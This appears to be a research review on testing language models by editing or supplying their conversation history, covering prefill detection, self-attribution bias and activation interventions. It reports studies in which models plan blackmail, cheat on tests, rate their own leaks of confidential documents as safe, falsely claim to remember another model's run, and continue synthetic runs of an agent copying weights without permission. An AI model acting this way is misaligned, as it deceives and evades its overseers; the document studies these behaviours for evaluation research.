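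This bias would make self-preservation look more important, so it is unlikely to explain an effect near zero. It is a bigger problem for the planning sentences, because a run in which the model never again writes anything like a plan to blackmail will rarely end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed. The insertion experiment avoids this bias by selecting only on the new sentence, before the model has written the later text.

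He et al. found a related distortion when language models judged which step of an agent's run was decisive. In 59 of 70 runs, the judge chose a later step when it was shown the later steps than when it was not.

### Changing one number in a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, looked at what happens inside a model after an edit. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and had it add pairs of three-digit numbers. Its own reasoning varied in format, so they generated 256 chains of reasoning that were identical except for the numbers. For 111 + 435, the chain runs

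111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The researchers then changed one number and checked what the model wrote next. For example, if they changed the second 511 to 611, a model that relied on this number would write 641, while one that got the result some other way would still write 541. The model carried the altered number through in 39.3% of cases on average across the five steps they tested, and in 21.1% of cases for the step in this example.

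They next let the model continue freely, and two people labelled 60 of the continuations. In 73.3% the model explicitly corrected the error, typically with a question mark or "Wait". In 13.3% it continued with the wrong number but still gave the correct total, and in 10.0% it added an unnecessary step that brought the sum back to the right answer. In only 3.3% did it carry the error through to a wrong total. The 60 continuations came from just five sums. When a language model labelled all 3,072 continuations, it counted explicit corrections in 66.6% and wrong totals in 11.7%.

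One explanation is that the model never needed the written steps, because it can add three-digit numbers without them. Another is that it normally uses the steps but stops relying on one that looks wrong. To find out which is right, Kang and colleagues intervened inside the model, using the step that produces 541.

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. The researchers left the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal values for the number at a single layer with values from a run that contained the altered number. When they did this at a layer from 5 to 19, the model mostly wrote the altered result. At earlier or later layers, it mostly wrote the original one. They infer that the early layers check the number for problems, so a change made after that check goes undetected. By the last layers, the model has already computed its answer.

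They then controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded the attention patterns from 20 other sums with no altered numbers and forced the model to use these patterns while it read the altered text. It wrote the altered result 73.3% of the time (matching the correction rate by coincidence), compared with 21.1% when its attention was free to adjust. As a control, they forced it to use patterns from sums that did contain an altered number, and the rate was 14.7%. Freezing the attention therefore raised the rate only when the patterns came from unaltered text.

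### Does the edit change the mechanism?

Kang and colleagues conclude that an intervention can change the mechanism it is meant to measure. In ordinary runs the model may calculate 541 from 511, but after the edit it shifts its attention and gets the result from elsewhere. A researcher who relied on the 21.1% figure would underestimate how much the model normally uses that step.

The attention results are good evidence for this at the step the researchers examined, but weaker evidence elsewhere. Most other steps showed a smaller difference. At the step where the model first states the total, both kinds of frozen attention lowered the rate. The researchers suspect this is because freezing damages the model's processing. The "ordinary" runs were also machine-made chains in a standard format, though they resembled the model's own. With other prompts, and with a small DeepSeek model, most steps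 were either almost always or almost never carried through.

Another of their results helps explain what triggers the shift. The number 511 appears twice in the chain, first as a result and then as the start of the next addition. Changing only the first copy altered the next result in 9.4% of cases, and changing only the second did so in 21.1%. Changing both altered it every time, even though 111 + 400 = 611 is wrong. The model therefore abandoned the number at this step because the two copies disagreed, not because the arithmetic was false. Similarly, when the researchers changed only the last statement of the total, the model always gave the user the original answer, but when they changed the last two statements, it gave the altered answer 99.2% of the time.

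This suggests that edits to a conversation should change every copy of a fact. If the assistant repeats the 60-day deadline in a later message, changing only the first mention could make the edit look ineffective.

It also suggests that the model is reacting to an inconsistency rather than to the tampering itself. If GPT-OSS-20B had written 611 by mistake, it would have read the same text and calculated the same probabilities for what came next. The edit therefore correctly measures what happens after such a mistake, but not how the model uses the correct number in a run without the mistake.

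### From sums to refunds

Arithmetic is a demanding test of premise 3 because the model can find the right answer without the edited step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used a task where the answer is harder to know in advance. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a list of facts about invented words and had it follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each word it reached. In 88.2% of 873 cases, replacing one of these words with another changed the final answer to the one the new word implied.

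Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also changed the model's internal values instead of the text, and this produced the implied answer in only 76.9% of cases. In the addition experiment, however, changing the internal values in the middle layers had more effect than editing the text. So text edits do not consistently understate how much a model relies on a step. The two experiments used different models and tasks, but the contrast fits the idea that models repair an edit more readily when they have another way to reach the answer.

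*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step of a model's reasoning rarely had a meaningful effect, because the model could recover the answer from other steps.

Conversations contain both kinds of information. If a customer mentions a budget only once, the model has nowhere else to find it, so an edit to the budget should usually carry through. The kettle deadline is more like the sum, because the system prompt also gives it. A tester who starts from a conversation in which the model correctly wrote 30 days, and changes this to 60, is introducing an error that the model can check against the system prompt. A tester who starts from the recorded mistake and changes 60 to 30 is removing a contradiction with the system prompt, although the customer's "Great" now fits less well. The two experiments could give different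 estimates of the deadline's effect, so it is worth running both. (Unedited prefixes from real conversations should be less of a problem, and OpenAI found that they caused only a small error.)

The tester should also examine the model's reasoning, not just its final decision. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that inserting random text or characters often made the rest of a model's reasoning more than 50% longer, even when the model still reached the right answer. Paraphrasing the reasoning in a different style shortened it by about 60% for most models. If an edited deadline leaves the refund rate unchanged but doubles the length of the reasoning, the model is probably not processing the history as it would an ordinary one. Asking the model whether something looks altered is less useful. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains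 of Thought?* (2026) reports that models detect changes to their reasoning only slightly better than chance.

### When to write the text by hand

Resampling keeps the text natural, but it requires many attempts when the model seldom writes the message the tester needs. If the model gives a 60-day deadline once in 500 attempts, collecting 20 examples takes about 10,000. Some samplers also discard the least likely tokens at every step, which can make a rare message impossible. Macar and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Yet rare messages often matter, because a developer may want to know what would happen after a mistake that the model has made only once.

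The few examples that appear may also be unusual in other ways. A model that normally gives the correct deadline might write "60 days" only in replies where it also guesses at other shop rules. Those replies are natural, but the other guesses could lead to more refunds. A handwritten message that changes only the deadline avoids this problem but is less natural. If both methods give similar approval rates, neither problem is likely to explain the result.

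Inserted text can also have strong effects. In thought editing, researchers insert sentences into a model's reasoning to steer it away from unwanted behaviour. In one comparison across five settings, including blackmail and cheating on tests, inserting fixed sentences at random points generally worked better than resampling. This seems to contradict Macar and colleagues, but the two studies resampled differently. Macar and colleagues kept new sentences that expressed a particular idea, such as doubt. The thought-editing researchers had the model rewrite its text until certain words disappeared, and it usually expressed the same intention in other words. They also inserted sentences repeatedly, which gave the model less chance to return to its original plan.

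When the goal is steering, an inserted sentence only has to change the model's behaviour as intended, even if the model would never have written it. But stopping a behaviour with an insertion doesn't necessarily show what caused it, just as repairing a failed run doesn't necessarily show why it failed.

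## The influence of the model's own earlier replies

The false deadline in the kettle conversation could lead to a refund in several ways. The model might use it as information about the shop's rules. It might follow the error as an example of how the assistant behaves in this conversation, so that one careless reply makes another more likely. Or it might treat the deadline as a commitment and keep its later replies consistent with what it told the customer, even though the system prompt gives a different rule. Correcting the deadline removes all three influences at once, so a drop in refunds can't be traced to any one of them.

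A tester can learn more with a role swap, which moves the sentence to a different speaker. "Returns are accepted within 60 days" can go in an assistant message or a customer message, or be left out. It also helps to add a version in which the assistant makes an unrelated mistake instead, such as offering free delivery when the system prompt sets a charge. The table gives the number of refunds to expect if the stated deadline affects the model's replies in only one way.

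| The deadline acts as | Sentence left out | In a customer message | In an assistant message | Unrelated assistant mistake instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Few | Many | Many | Few |
| An example | Few | Few | Many | Many |
| A commitment | Few | Few | Many | Few |

Real results will be less tidy, because the deadline may affect the reply in more than one way and because models give more weight to some speakers than others. A customer who wants a refund has a reason to exaggerate the deadline, so the model may give the sentence less weight in a customer message than it would elsewhere. Putting the deadline in a tool message, as the result of looking up the shop's policy, would help to check whether the speaker makes a difference.

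### Conversations with the replies removed

Leaving out the model's earlier replies shows whether they matter. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of people's real chats with language models. Four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply from the full history and from several shortened versions. GPT-5 then judged which reply was better.

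Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better results than keeping the full text, and keeping only the last exchange often did as well as keeping the whole history. Quality fell modestly when the researchers kept all the user's messages but replaced every reply with a placeholder, and much further when they deleted the whole history.

Many user messages don't depend on the assistant's earlier replies. Huang and colleagues used a language model to classify user messages, and it labelled 36.4% as answerable on their own. Others need only the user's own earlier messages. But some do need the assistant's replies. For example, one user asked for references and then wrote "The second one is not working", which makes no sense without the assistant's list.

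The replies in these histories came from the chat logs, so the tested models had not written them. When the researchers used each model's own replies instead, removing those replies often made no difference. This may be partly because the users were responding to the logged replies, so their messages fit the new ones less well, which would make the new ones less useful to keep.

Earlier replies also did some harm. In one conversation, the user asked for code using a method called UMAP and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. When the model could see its earlier code, it copied a setting that belonged to UMAP and introduced a bug. It wrote a correct program when the earlier code was removed. A second language model looked for such carried-over errors in 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 (14.3%), across 59 of 150 conversations.

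Huang and colleagues then took the 96 flagged replies in the three most common categories, replaced the earlier assistant messages with unrelated text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The judge flagged none of the new replies. The length of the earlier messages is therefore an unlikely cause, but removing those messages partly guaranteed the result, since an error can't carry over from a message that is no longer there. Because the researchers chose only flagged replies, some of the new replies would probably have gone unflagged even if the conversations had been left unedited.

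Tasks with a right answer avoid the first of these problems. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models 48 maths problems whose details arrived one message at a time. At each turn the model saw either the whole conversation or only the user's messages.

| Model | Solved with its own replies | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 89.6% |
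| Llama-4 Scout | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.3% | 35.4% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. In the early turns, Mistral-7B could reply that it needed more information, which was usually right. With those replies in the history, it tended to ask for more information at the last turn too, even though it then had everything it needed. This looks like imitation, since the earlier replies contained no false fact for the model to rely on. But removing the replies also shortened the history and brought the user's messages closer together, so Şenol does not attribute the whole effect to what the replies contained.

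### Why errors come in runs

A model that has just made a mistake often makes another, but this alone doesn't show that the first mistake caused the second. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured this persistence for false answers, refusals and sycophancy (giving way to the user's opinion). They built 100 conversations for each combination of six datasets and three open-weight models, from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, by asking the model one question after another.

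They describe each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Here the state is + if a reply shows the behaviour and − if it doesn't. Their measure of persistence is

trace = P(+ | +) + P(− | −),

the chance that the behaviour continues once present plus the chance that it stays away once absent. If the previous state makes no difference, the trace is 1. The average was 1.31. Refusals persisted most: on Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, a refusal followed a refusal 89% of the time and an answer followed an answer 70% of the time, which gives 1.59. For false answers the trace was only 1.12 or 1.13.

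A trace above 1 can arise even if the model ignores its earlier replies. Suppose half the conversations are about a hard topic, on which the model gets 80% of questions wrong, and half are about an easy one, on which it gets 20% wrong. Overall, half its answers are wrong, and two consecutive answers are both wrong with probability 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34. The chance of an error after an error is therefore 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. The chance of a correct answer after a correct answer is also 0.68, so the trace is 1.36. It exceeds 1 because an error probably comes from a conversation on the hard topic, where the next answer is also likely to be wrong.

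Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so their conversations are vulnerable to this problem. When they shuffled the questions, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that earlier replies have less influence when the topic keeps changing. That may be true, but shuffling also breaks up the runs of hard questions, so the trace would have fallen anyway.

The researchers also ran a better test, on Llama 3.1 8B, that held the question fixed. They selected questions that had appeared both after a reply with the behaviour and after one without it, and checked whether the new reply tended to match the previous one in this respect. The trace, which is the sum of the two probabilities, was between 1.03 and 1.20, depending on the dataset. On the two refusal datasets it was 1.17 and 1.05, compared with averages of 1.57 and 1.59 across the three models in the main test.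 The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that much of the persistence in the main test came from asking similar questions in a row. Even with the question fixed, the rest of the conversation could differ along with the previous reply, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not strictly demonstrated causation.

### Planting errors in the history

An experimenter can remove the influence of difficulty by deciding which earlier answers are wrong. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, did this with a very simple task. The model gets a list of words, each with a number. In each turn the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

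When every answer in the history is correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn comes from the length of the conversation. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 lost little accuracy to length and were almost perfect at turn 100. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, as it did for smaller models, so making models larger had not solved the problem of earlier errors.

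This result suggests that the model imitates its earlier mistakes more than it uses them as information. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that accepted a wrong total and added the right number to it would therefore still be counted as correct. They suggest that a language model continues its text in the most likely way, and that after many mistakes another mistake is a likely continuation.

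Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may be why. Models that reason are now common, so planted errors may do less harm in simple sums than they did with the non-reasoning models of 2025.

In *The Cost of Failure*, Wang, An and colleagues (2026) compared the correlation between failed actions in the history and task completion with the effect of inserting failed actions in the same setting. They used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. In ordinary runs, the model completed 40.1% of tasks when the history contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. They then paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions that neither changed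 anything in the simulated house nor used up any of the model's remaining actions.

One inserted failure lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 4.7 percentage points, and three lowered it by 8.2 to 8.8. Neutral text of the same length also lowered it, so the failures themselves accounted for only 1.9 to 3.8 points. Three failures are a smaller dose than a history that is 40% failures, so these results don't directly estimate how much of the 33-point gap is causal. Still, difficult tasks probably explain a large part of the gap, because they cause both failed actions and failed runs.

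### Starting afresh from the same draft

Removing a conversation's history usually also removes the work in it. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models revise a text up to eight times to meet strict requirements, such as an exact word count. After each draft, a program listed every remaining error. The researchers kept the latest draft and removed only what came before it.

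On the tasks with an exact word count, 84.8% of failed runs contained a draft identical to an earlier one. The researchers took points where a draft had repeated and continued from each point twice, once with the whole history and once with only the task, the current draft and the feedback on it. The run with the whole history serves as the unedited replay.

Removing the earlier drafts raised the chance that the model would stop repeating itself at the next step by 42.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49.2 points for GLM-4 9B. But the share of runs that finally produced a text meeting the requirements rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and 5.0 points for GLM-4, to 8.3%. The earlier drafts therefore contributed to the repetition, but most runs still failed without them.

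In other combinations of model and task, the effect on the next step ranged from a gain of 36.0 points to a loss of 60.6 points. Where there was a loss, the earlier drafts may have helped the model by showing it what it had already tried. The effect on final success was much smaller, between −1.4 and +6.2 points in every combination except one with only 11 cases. Jiang and colleagues also found that some effects on the next step changed direction when they left out runs that had repeated a draft at the first revision.

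A tester who looked only at the next reply would therefore have greatly overestimated how much the history affected the outcome. In the kettle conversation, removing the promise of a full refund might change the wording of the model's next message but not whether the shop pays.

### The same content in another role

Moving content between a user message and the assistant's own turn can reverse its effect. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. They stopped 319 runs after the agent had entered a wrong value. They then edited the history, left the wrong value in the grid, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of the next few squares that the model got right, and those squares usually included the one with the error.

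| Edit to the history | Score after the edit | Score in the control |
|---|---|---|
| A user message points out the mistake and gives the right value | 66% | 51% (an empty note of the same length) |
| The agent's recorded action is changed to show it entering the right value | 44% | 50% (no such change) |

Both edits showed the model the right value, so that information can't explain why one helped and the other did harm. But the edits differed in more than role. The user's message was true and made clear that work remained, while the rewritten action was false and made the square look finished. This may have led the model to skip that square, but most of the loss occurred on other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain that part. They propose adding a false user message and a true statement in the agent's own turn to separate the effect of role from that of truth.

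Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closer to changing the role alone. They asked ten models to rate actions, such as changes to a program, for correctness or risk. The action appeared either in a user message, presented for review, or in an earlier assistant message, followed by the request for a rating. Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was in the assistant message.

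The leniency was greater for bad work than for good. When GPT-5 reviewed its own code changes in a user message, a change that worked had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than one that didn't. That chance fell to 92% when the changes were in the model's own earlier turn. In some tests with confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 rated leaking them 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when the action was in a user message, and 0 when it was in the model's own earlier turn.

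Telling the model who had written the work made little difference. Ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt attributed the work to the model, to another model or to nobody. Putting the work in an assistant turn did not always produce the effect either. Claude Sonnet 4 distinguished good from bad changes by GPT-5 equally well whether they were presented as its own or in a user message. The effect was generally strongest when the model had written the work itself, but it also appeared in some tests with supplied actions, including a set of computer tasks that involved scam emails and fake warnings.

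This matters for premise 4, that models treat supplied assistant turns as their own. If a tester writes the false deadline by hand, the model may stand by it less firmly than by a deadline it produced itself, in which case the experiment will underestimate the effect of a real mistake. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models in some way recognise their own answers, though this does not show whether they can say so when asked.

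### Showing or hiding the first answer

A model committed to its earlier replies would be lenient towards its own work. Khullar and colleagues also looked for this leniency in multiple-choice questions. Models rated every option, chose one, and then rated every option again. Singling out any option might raise its rating through simple anchoring, so the researchers compared the chosen option with the others. The models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen.

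A tester can look for commitment in the kettle conversation by asking for the decision twice. In one version, the first decision stays in the history as the assistant's own. In another, it appears in the customer's message as a different employee's decision. In a third, the tester hides it. The hidden version is necessary because a model's two decisions can match without any commitment. If the model approves 90% of refunds and makes each decision independently, two decisions will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Only agreement above that level is evidence that seeing the first answer influenced the second.

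### When earlier replies help

Whether a reply helps depends partly on whether it is still true. Pakhomov and colleagues tested this in AppWorld, the simulated collection of phone apps, with the same two models. They stopped each agent just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the tool message reported success or failure and whether the database contained the change.

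| | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change is in the database | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| Change is missing | 28% | 45% |

The models did better when the message matched the database, and the difference between the two rows was clearly positive in six of the eight models that Pakhomov and colleagues tested. A model can skip a step that is recorded as complete, which saves work but leaves the task unfinished if the step never happened. The failure message also stated that no data had changed, which may have added to the effect.

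Removing the model's earlier replies helped with Şenol's maths problems but somewhat reduced quality in real chats. Similarly, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, it helped with function calls but hurt code. An early guess at a maths answer is seldom worth keeping, but a user may ask for changes to an essay that exists only in an earlier reply.

Researchers disagree about how much the effect depends on the model. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 would benefit from its earlier replies, and it also worked well for the other models they tested, which suggests that the conversation matters more than the model. In the revision experiments by Jiang and colleagues, however, the same reset helped some models stop repeating themselves but made others do it more. The model may matter more in repeated attempts at one text, where its own habits have more chance to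 build up, than in chats where the user keeps raising new questions.

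## Whether models notice that their earlier turns were supplied

Many experiments on earlier replies use text that the tested model didn't write, so they depend on premise 4, that the model treats such text as its own. If the supplied text is exactly what the model would have written, the model receives the same history and gives every reply the same probability, unless the provider also passes along hidden reasoning. Premise 4 can therefore fail only when the supplied text differs from the model's own.

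Wang and colleagues use the term prefill awareness for a model's ability to tell supplied text from its own, and they measure it by detection and resistance. A model detects supplied text if it says, when asked, that the text was supplied. It resists if its reply moves away from where the text leads, whether or not it comments on the text. For example, a model resists without detecting if it refuses the kettle refund despite the handwritten deadline but says the deadline message was its own.

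### A test with nothing at stake

A model that backs away from a supplied confession of fraud may have noticed the tampering, or it may just be refusing to go along with fraud. To avoid this ambiguity, Wang and colleagues asked about harmless preferences, such as "Ceramic mug or glass tumbler for your drink?" They had GPT-5 write 3,000 of these questions and kept 1,527 after removing duplicates. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice across all seven rewordings on 652 of them, and eight models had enough stable preferences to include.

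In the main test, the tested model wrote one text arguing for its usual choice and another arguing against it. The researchers then supplied these texts in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or in a complete past turn. After the model replied, they asked whether any of its earlier content had been inserted, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" immediately, without reasoning. GPT-5 judged whether the reply had resisted the supplied text.

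Opus 4.5 flagged about 35% of the opposing texts when they were in its reasoning or at the start of its reply, but only 9% of those in a past turn. It never flagged text that it had really written. The researchers combine the two kinds of error into one score:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supplied texts flagged + share of genuine texts accepted).

For reasoning, this gives ½ × (35.2% + 100%) = 67.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The model caught only 35.2% of the tampering, much less than the score might suggest. It resisted in 48.6% of the reasoning trials, more often than it detected the tampering.

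These detection rates depend heavily on how the model is questioned. With the most effective prompting Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the texts in its reasoning. For opposing past turns, balanced accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% if the model could reason first or had read an explanation of how such tampering works. Accuracy fell in every condition when the model was asked only whether it had written every word, with no mention of tampering. A low detection rate on a quick question is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect supplied text.

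A system message warning the model that some assistant content might not be its own raised resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points and detection by 24 to 28. But the warning also made Opus 4.5 more likely to depart from answers it really had given. In untampered conversations with a past turn, the rate of this false resistance rose from 1% to 12%.

### Detecting and resisting are different things

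The table divides Opus 4.5's responses to opposing texts into four groups. Wang and colleagues give the two middle columns, and the others follow from their totals by subtraction.

| Where the text was | Detected and resisted | Resisted only | Detected only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 24% | 25% | 11% | 40% |
| Start of the reply | 7% | 12% | 28% | 53% |
| Complete past turn | 5% | 28% | 4% | 63% |

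When the researchers supplied the start of a reply, Opus 4.5 often went along with the text but, when asked, said it hadn't written it. When they supplied a past turn, the form that matters most for edited histories, it did this in only 4% of cases. More often (28%), it changed its answer but still accepted the earlier one as its own. A tester who only asked whether the model had written the turn would conclude that Opus 4.5 accepted 91% of these turns as its own, although it abandoned the supplied answer in about a third of all cases.

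Across all the models, positions and directions of argument, average rates of detection and resistance had a correlation of only 0.08, but the two can still be related in individual trials. In the reasoning trials, Opus 4.5 resisted about 69% of the texts it detected and 38% of those it didn't. This doesn't show that detection led to resistance, because the researchers asked about tampering after the reply, and a model that had just contradicted the supplied text could use the contradiction as a clue. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had flagged a past turn, it cited a contradiction in about half of cases.

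Wang and colleagues also had other models rephrase the texts in a different style without changing the argument. They report the effects as odds ratios, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For Opus 4.5, a change of style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.73, which would raise a rate of 24% to 60%. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied them by only 1.74, which would raise 24% to 35%. The direction of the argument multiplied the odds of resistance by 32.4, which would raise 2% to 40%, and style had little or no effect on resistance.

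The finding that style matters for detection comes from Claude models. Gemini 3 Flash was no better at detecting text that another model had rephrased, but it was more likely to flag text that opposed its preference. Four of the eight models hardly ever flagged anything in the standard tests. For some of them, the differences in style may have been too small. Gemma 3 27B flagged 1% of texts in capital letters with exclamation marks, but 96% of texts in a babyish internet dialect full of words like "h-hewwo".

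### Rejecting the content or recognising the tampering

A stable preference could explain resistance more simply than awareness does. A model that prefers indie games may say so whenever anyone asks, whatever the conversation contains and whoever wrote it. It would then reject an argument for blockbusters without recognising that someone had supplied it.

Whether a text argues for or against Opus 4.5's usual choice has little effect on the odds that the model flags it, so most of the detection must come from something other than disagreement. Texts that argue for the usual choice are a good control because the model would almost never flag them if it flagged texts only when it disagreed with them.

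If the text argues for indie games and the model chooses indie games, the model could be following the text or ignoring it, and the researchers count both as no resistance. Such cases are therefore a poor control for resistance, and the very large effect of direction on resistance partly results from how the researchers measure it.

A better control would be a genuine earlier reply in which the model chose blockbusters. If the model abandoned that reply as often as a supplied one, awareness that the reply was supplied would not explain why. Wang and colleagues couldn't run this comparison on their main questions, because they had kept only those on which the model never made the other choice. In an extra test on questions where Opus 4.5 was less consistent, it resisted much less, while its detection rate hardly changed. We would expect this if resistance came from the strength of the preference.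 These questions would also suit the missing control, since the model sometimes gives the unusual answer by itself.

The researchers also tried 331 more serious questions, about everyday morality and traits such as power-seeking and deception. With text supplied in its reasoning, Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of the time, up from 48.7% on the earlier questions, but its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. In one conversation, the supplied turn contained the claim that it was morally wrong to wake a niece for school. Opus 4.5 reversed this but treated the mistake as its own, writing that its first response had been "overthinking it to an absurd degree".

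The simpler explanation therefore accounts for much of the resistance, which only partly eases the doubt about premise 4. The experiment is sound if a model abandons its own mistakes as readily as supplied ones, but these tests don't compare the two.

### Models that disown harmful answers

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, studied the same problem with harmful requests. They made ten open-weight models begin their replies with words of compliance, let them finish, and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Where the forced opening changed whether the model refused, the models said they had meant the reply an average of 25.3% of the time (27.3% in the paper's first version).

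Some models say they meant almost anything, so the researchers subtract this rate from the rate for ordinary replies:

recognition gap = P(claims the reply | ordinary) − P(claims the reply | forced opening).

The gap was largest, at 74.1 points, for Qwen3-14B, which claimed 86.8% of its ordinary replies and 12.7% of those with a forced opening. Models with 3 or 4 billion parameters had small or negative gaps.

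The forced replies were harmful, while the ordinary replies to these requests were mostly refusals. A large gap could therefore mean either that the models recognise supplied text or that they disown harmful text. Three further results help to separate these explanations.

When Nguyen and colleagues asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?" instead, the three larger Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not the opening was forced. They disowned the harmful replies without attributing them to anyone else.

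The researchers also forced harmless openings unrelated to the request. With these, the gap for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B was within one point of zero, compared with 22 and 42 points for harmful openings over the full set of requests. The simpler explanation fits these two models well. For two Gemma models, the gap was at least as large with harmless openings as with harmful ones, so harm can't be their only cue. They may have been reacting to an opening that didn't fit the question.

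Finally, the researchers edited six models to remove a direction, a pattern in the model's calculations, that is linked to refusing. The gap shrank to within six points of zero in all six. In four of them, removing a random direction also closed part of the gap, so some of the effect may come from any disturbance to the model. Still, much of what these models report about their own replies seems to depend on the same mechanism as refusal.

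Nguyen and colleagues trained nine models to answer the question about intention correctly. All six with at least 8 billion parameters improved, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and most of the trained models became more likely to comply after a harmful opening.

### Planting a thought before the answer

Experiments that change a model's internal activations can more directly separate recognising that a turn was supplied from disliking its content, because they can use inoffensive words. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but prefilled its answer with a random word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident.

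It could have worked this out by looking at the sentence again and judging "bread" an unlikely answer. Or it could have compared the word with what it had been about to say, which leaves traces in its activations, the internal values it calculates as it reads. To find out, Lindsey took the pattern of activations that represents bread and added it while the model was processing the sentence, before the supplied word. The text stayed exactly the same. Opus 4.1 now accepted the word as intended more often, and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. (People do something similar in experiments on choice blindness, where they explain choices they never made.)

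Lindsey repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words and ran two controls. Planting an unrelated concept tested whether any disturbance would reduce the denials as much, and the matching concept reduced them by more. Planting the matching concept after the supplied word, during the follow-up question, had no similar effect. The timing matters because a model merely inclined to talk about bread should have accepted the word in both cases. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, and many other Claude models showed a smaller one.

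Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a similar comparison in Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model. They asked the model to think of a food, explain why it was interesting, and then report whether someone had supplied the beginning of its answer. They began its reply with "Haggis is". On this and four similar topics, the model gave a probability between 56% and 99% that someone had supplied the beginning.

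The researchers then left the reply unchanged and replaced only the stored activations for the user's question with those from a prompt that asked about haggis. The model's probability of reporting a prefill fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. The reverse swap could make the model deny writing answers it had generated freely, and this worked at some point in the reply on all eight topics tested. The model therefore seems to classify a reply as its own or prefilled by comparing its topic with the one it was going to produce. Haggis is a good answer to the question, so neither dislike nor irrelevance explains the result.

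Both experiments suggest that a model infers whether it wrote a text, and that a tester can push its answer toward yes or no. A yes is useful because it means the text fits the model's predictions of what it would write, but the model has no memory of writing it.

Models also react to unfamiliar text without being asked about it. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models read replies to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the others. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own replies. This reaction appears to be separate from what a model says when asked, because changing only the activations that track surprise did not alter the model's answer about whether it had been prefilled.

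Supplied text can thus affect a model even when the model would not report that the text came from elsewhere. In particular, replies may vary more from run to run after a handwritten turn than after one the model wrote, so the tester should measure that variation on the handwritten history itself.

### What gives long histories away

Wang and colleagues also tested models on recorded agent runs, which are closer to what safety researchers use. In one test, 500 synthetic runs showed an agent doing something seriously wrong, such as copying a model's weights without permission. Each model continued the runs from partway through (a form of the sabotage-continuation evaluation) and was then asked whether the earlier messages were its own. Opus 4.5 answered no for 88% of the runs.

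That figure has no control, because the researchers had no genuine runs in which Opus 4.5 behaved so badly. A model that answered "not me" to every such run, including real ones, would score even higher. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to doing this with coding runs, answering "not me" to nearly all those it was shown, including most of its own successful ones.

The researchers did have genuine runs for harmless tasks, and the results on these varied with the task and the wording of the question. On coding runs, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80.0% with one version of the question and 52.2% with a version that asked it to reason first. On ordinary chats, it was near chance with every version. With the version on which Opus 4.5 scored 80.0%, GPT-5.2 scored 74.0% on chats and 41.0% on coding runs.

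Some models used clues that have little to do with authorship. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had succeeded. After reading a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini claimed it and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process."

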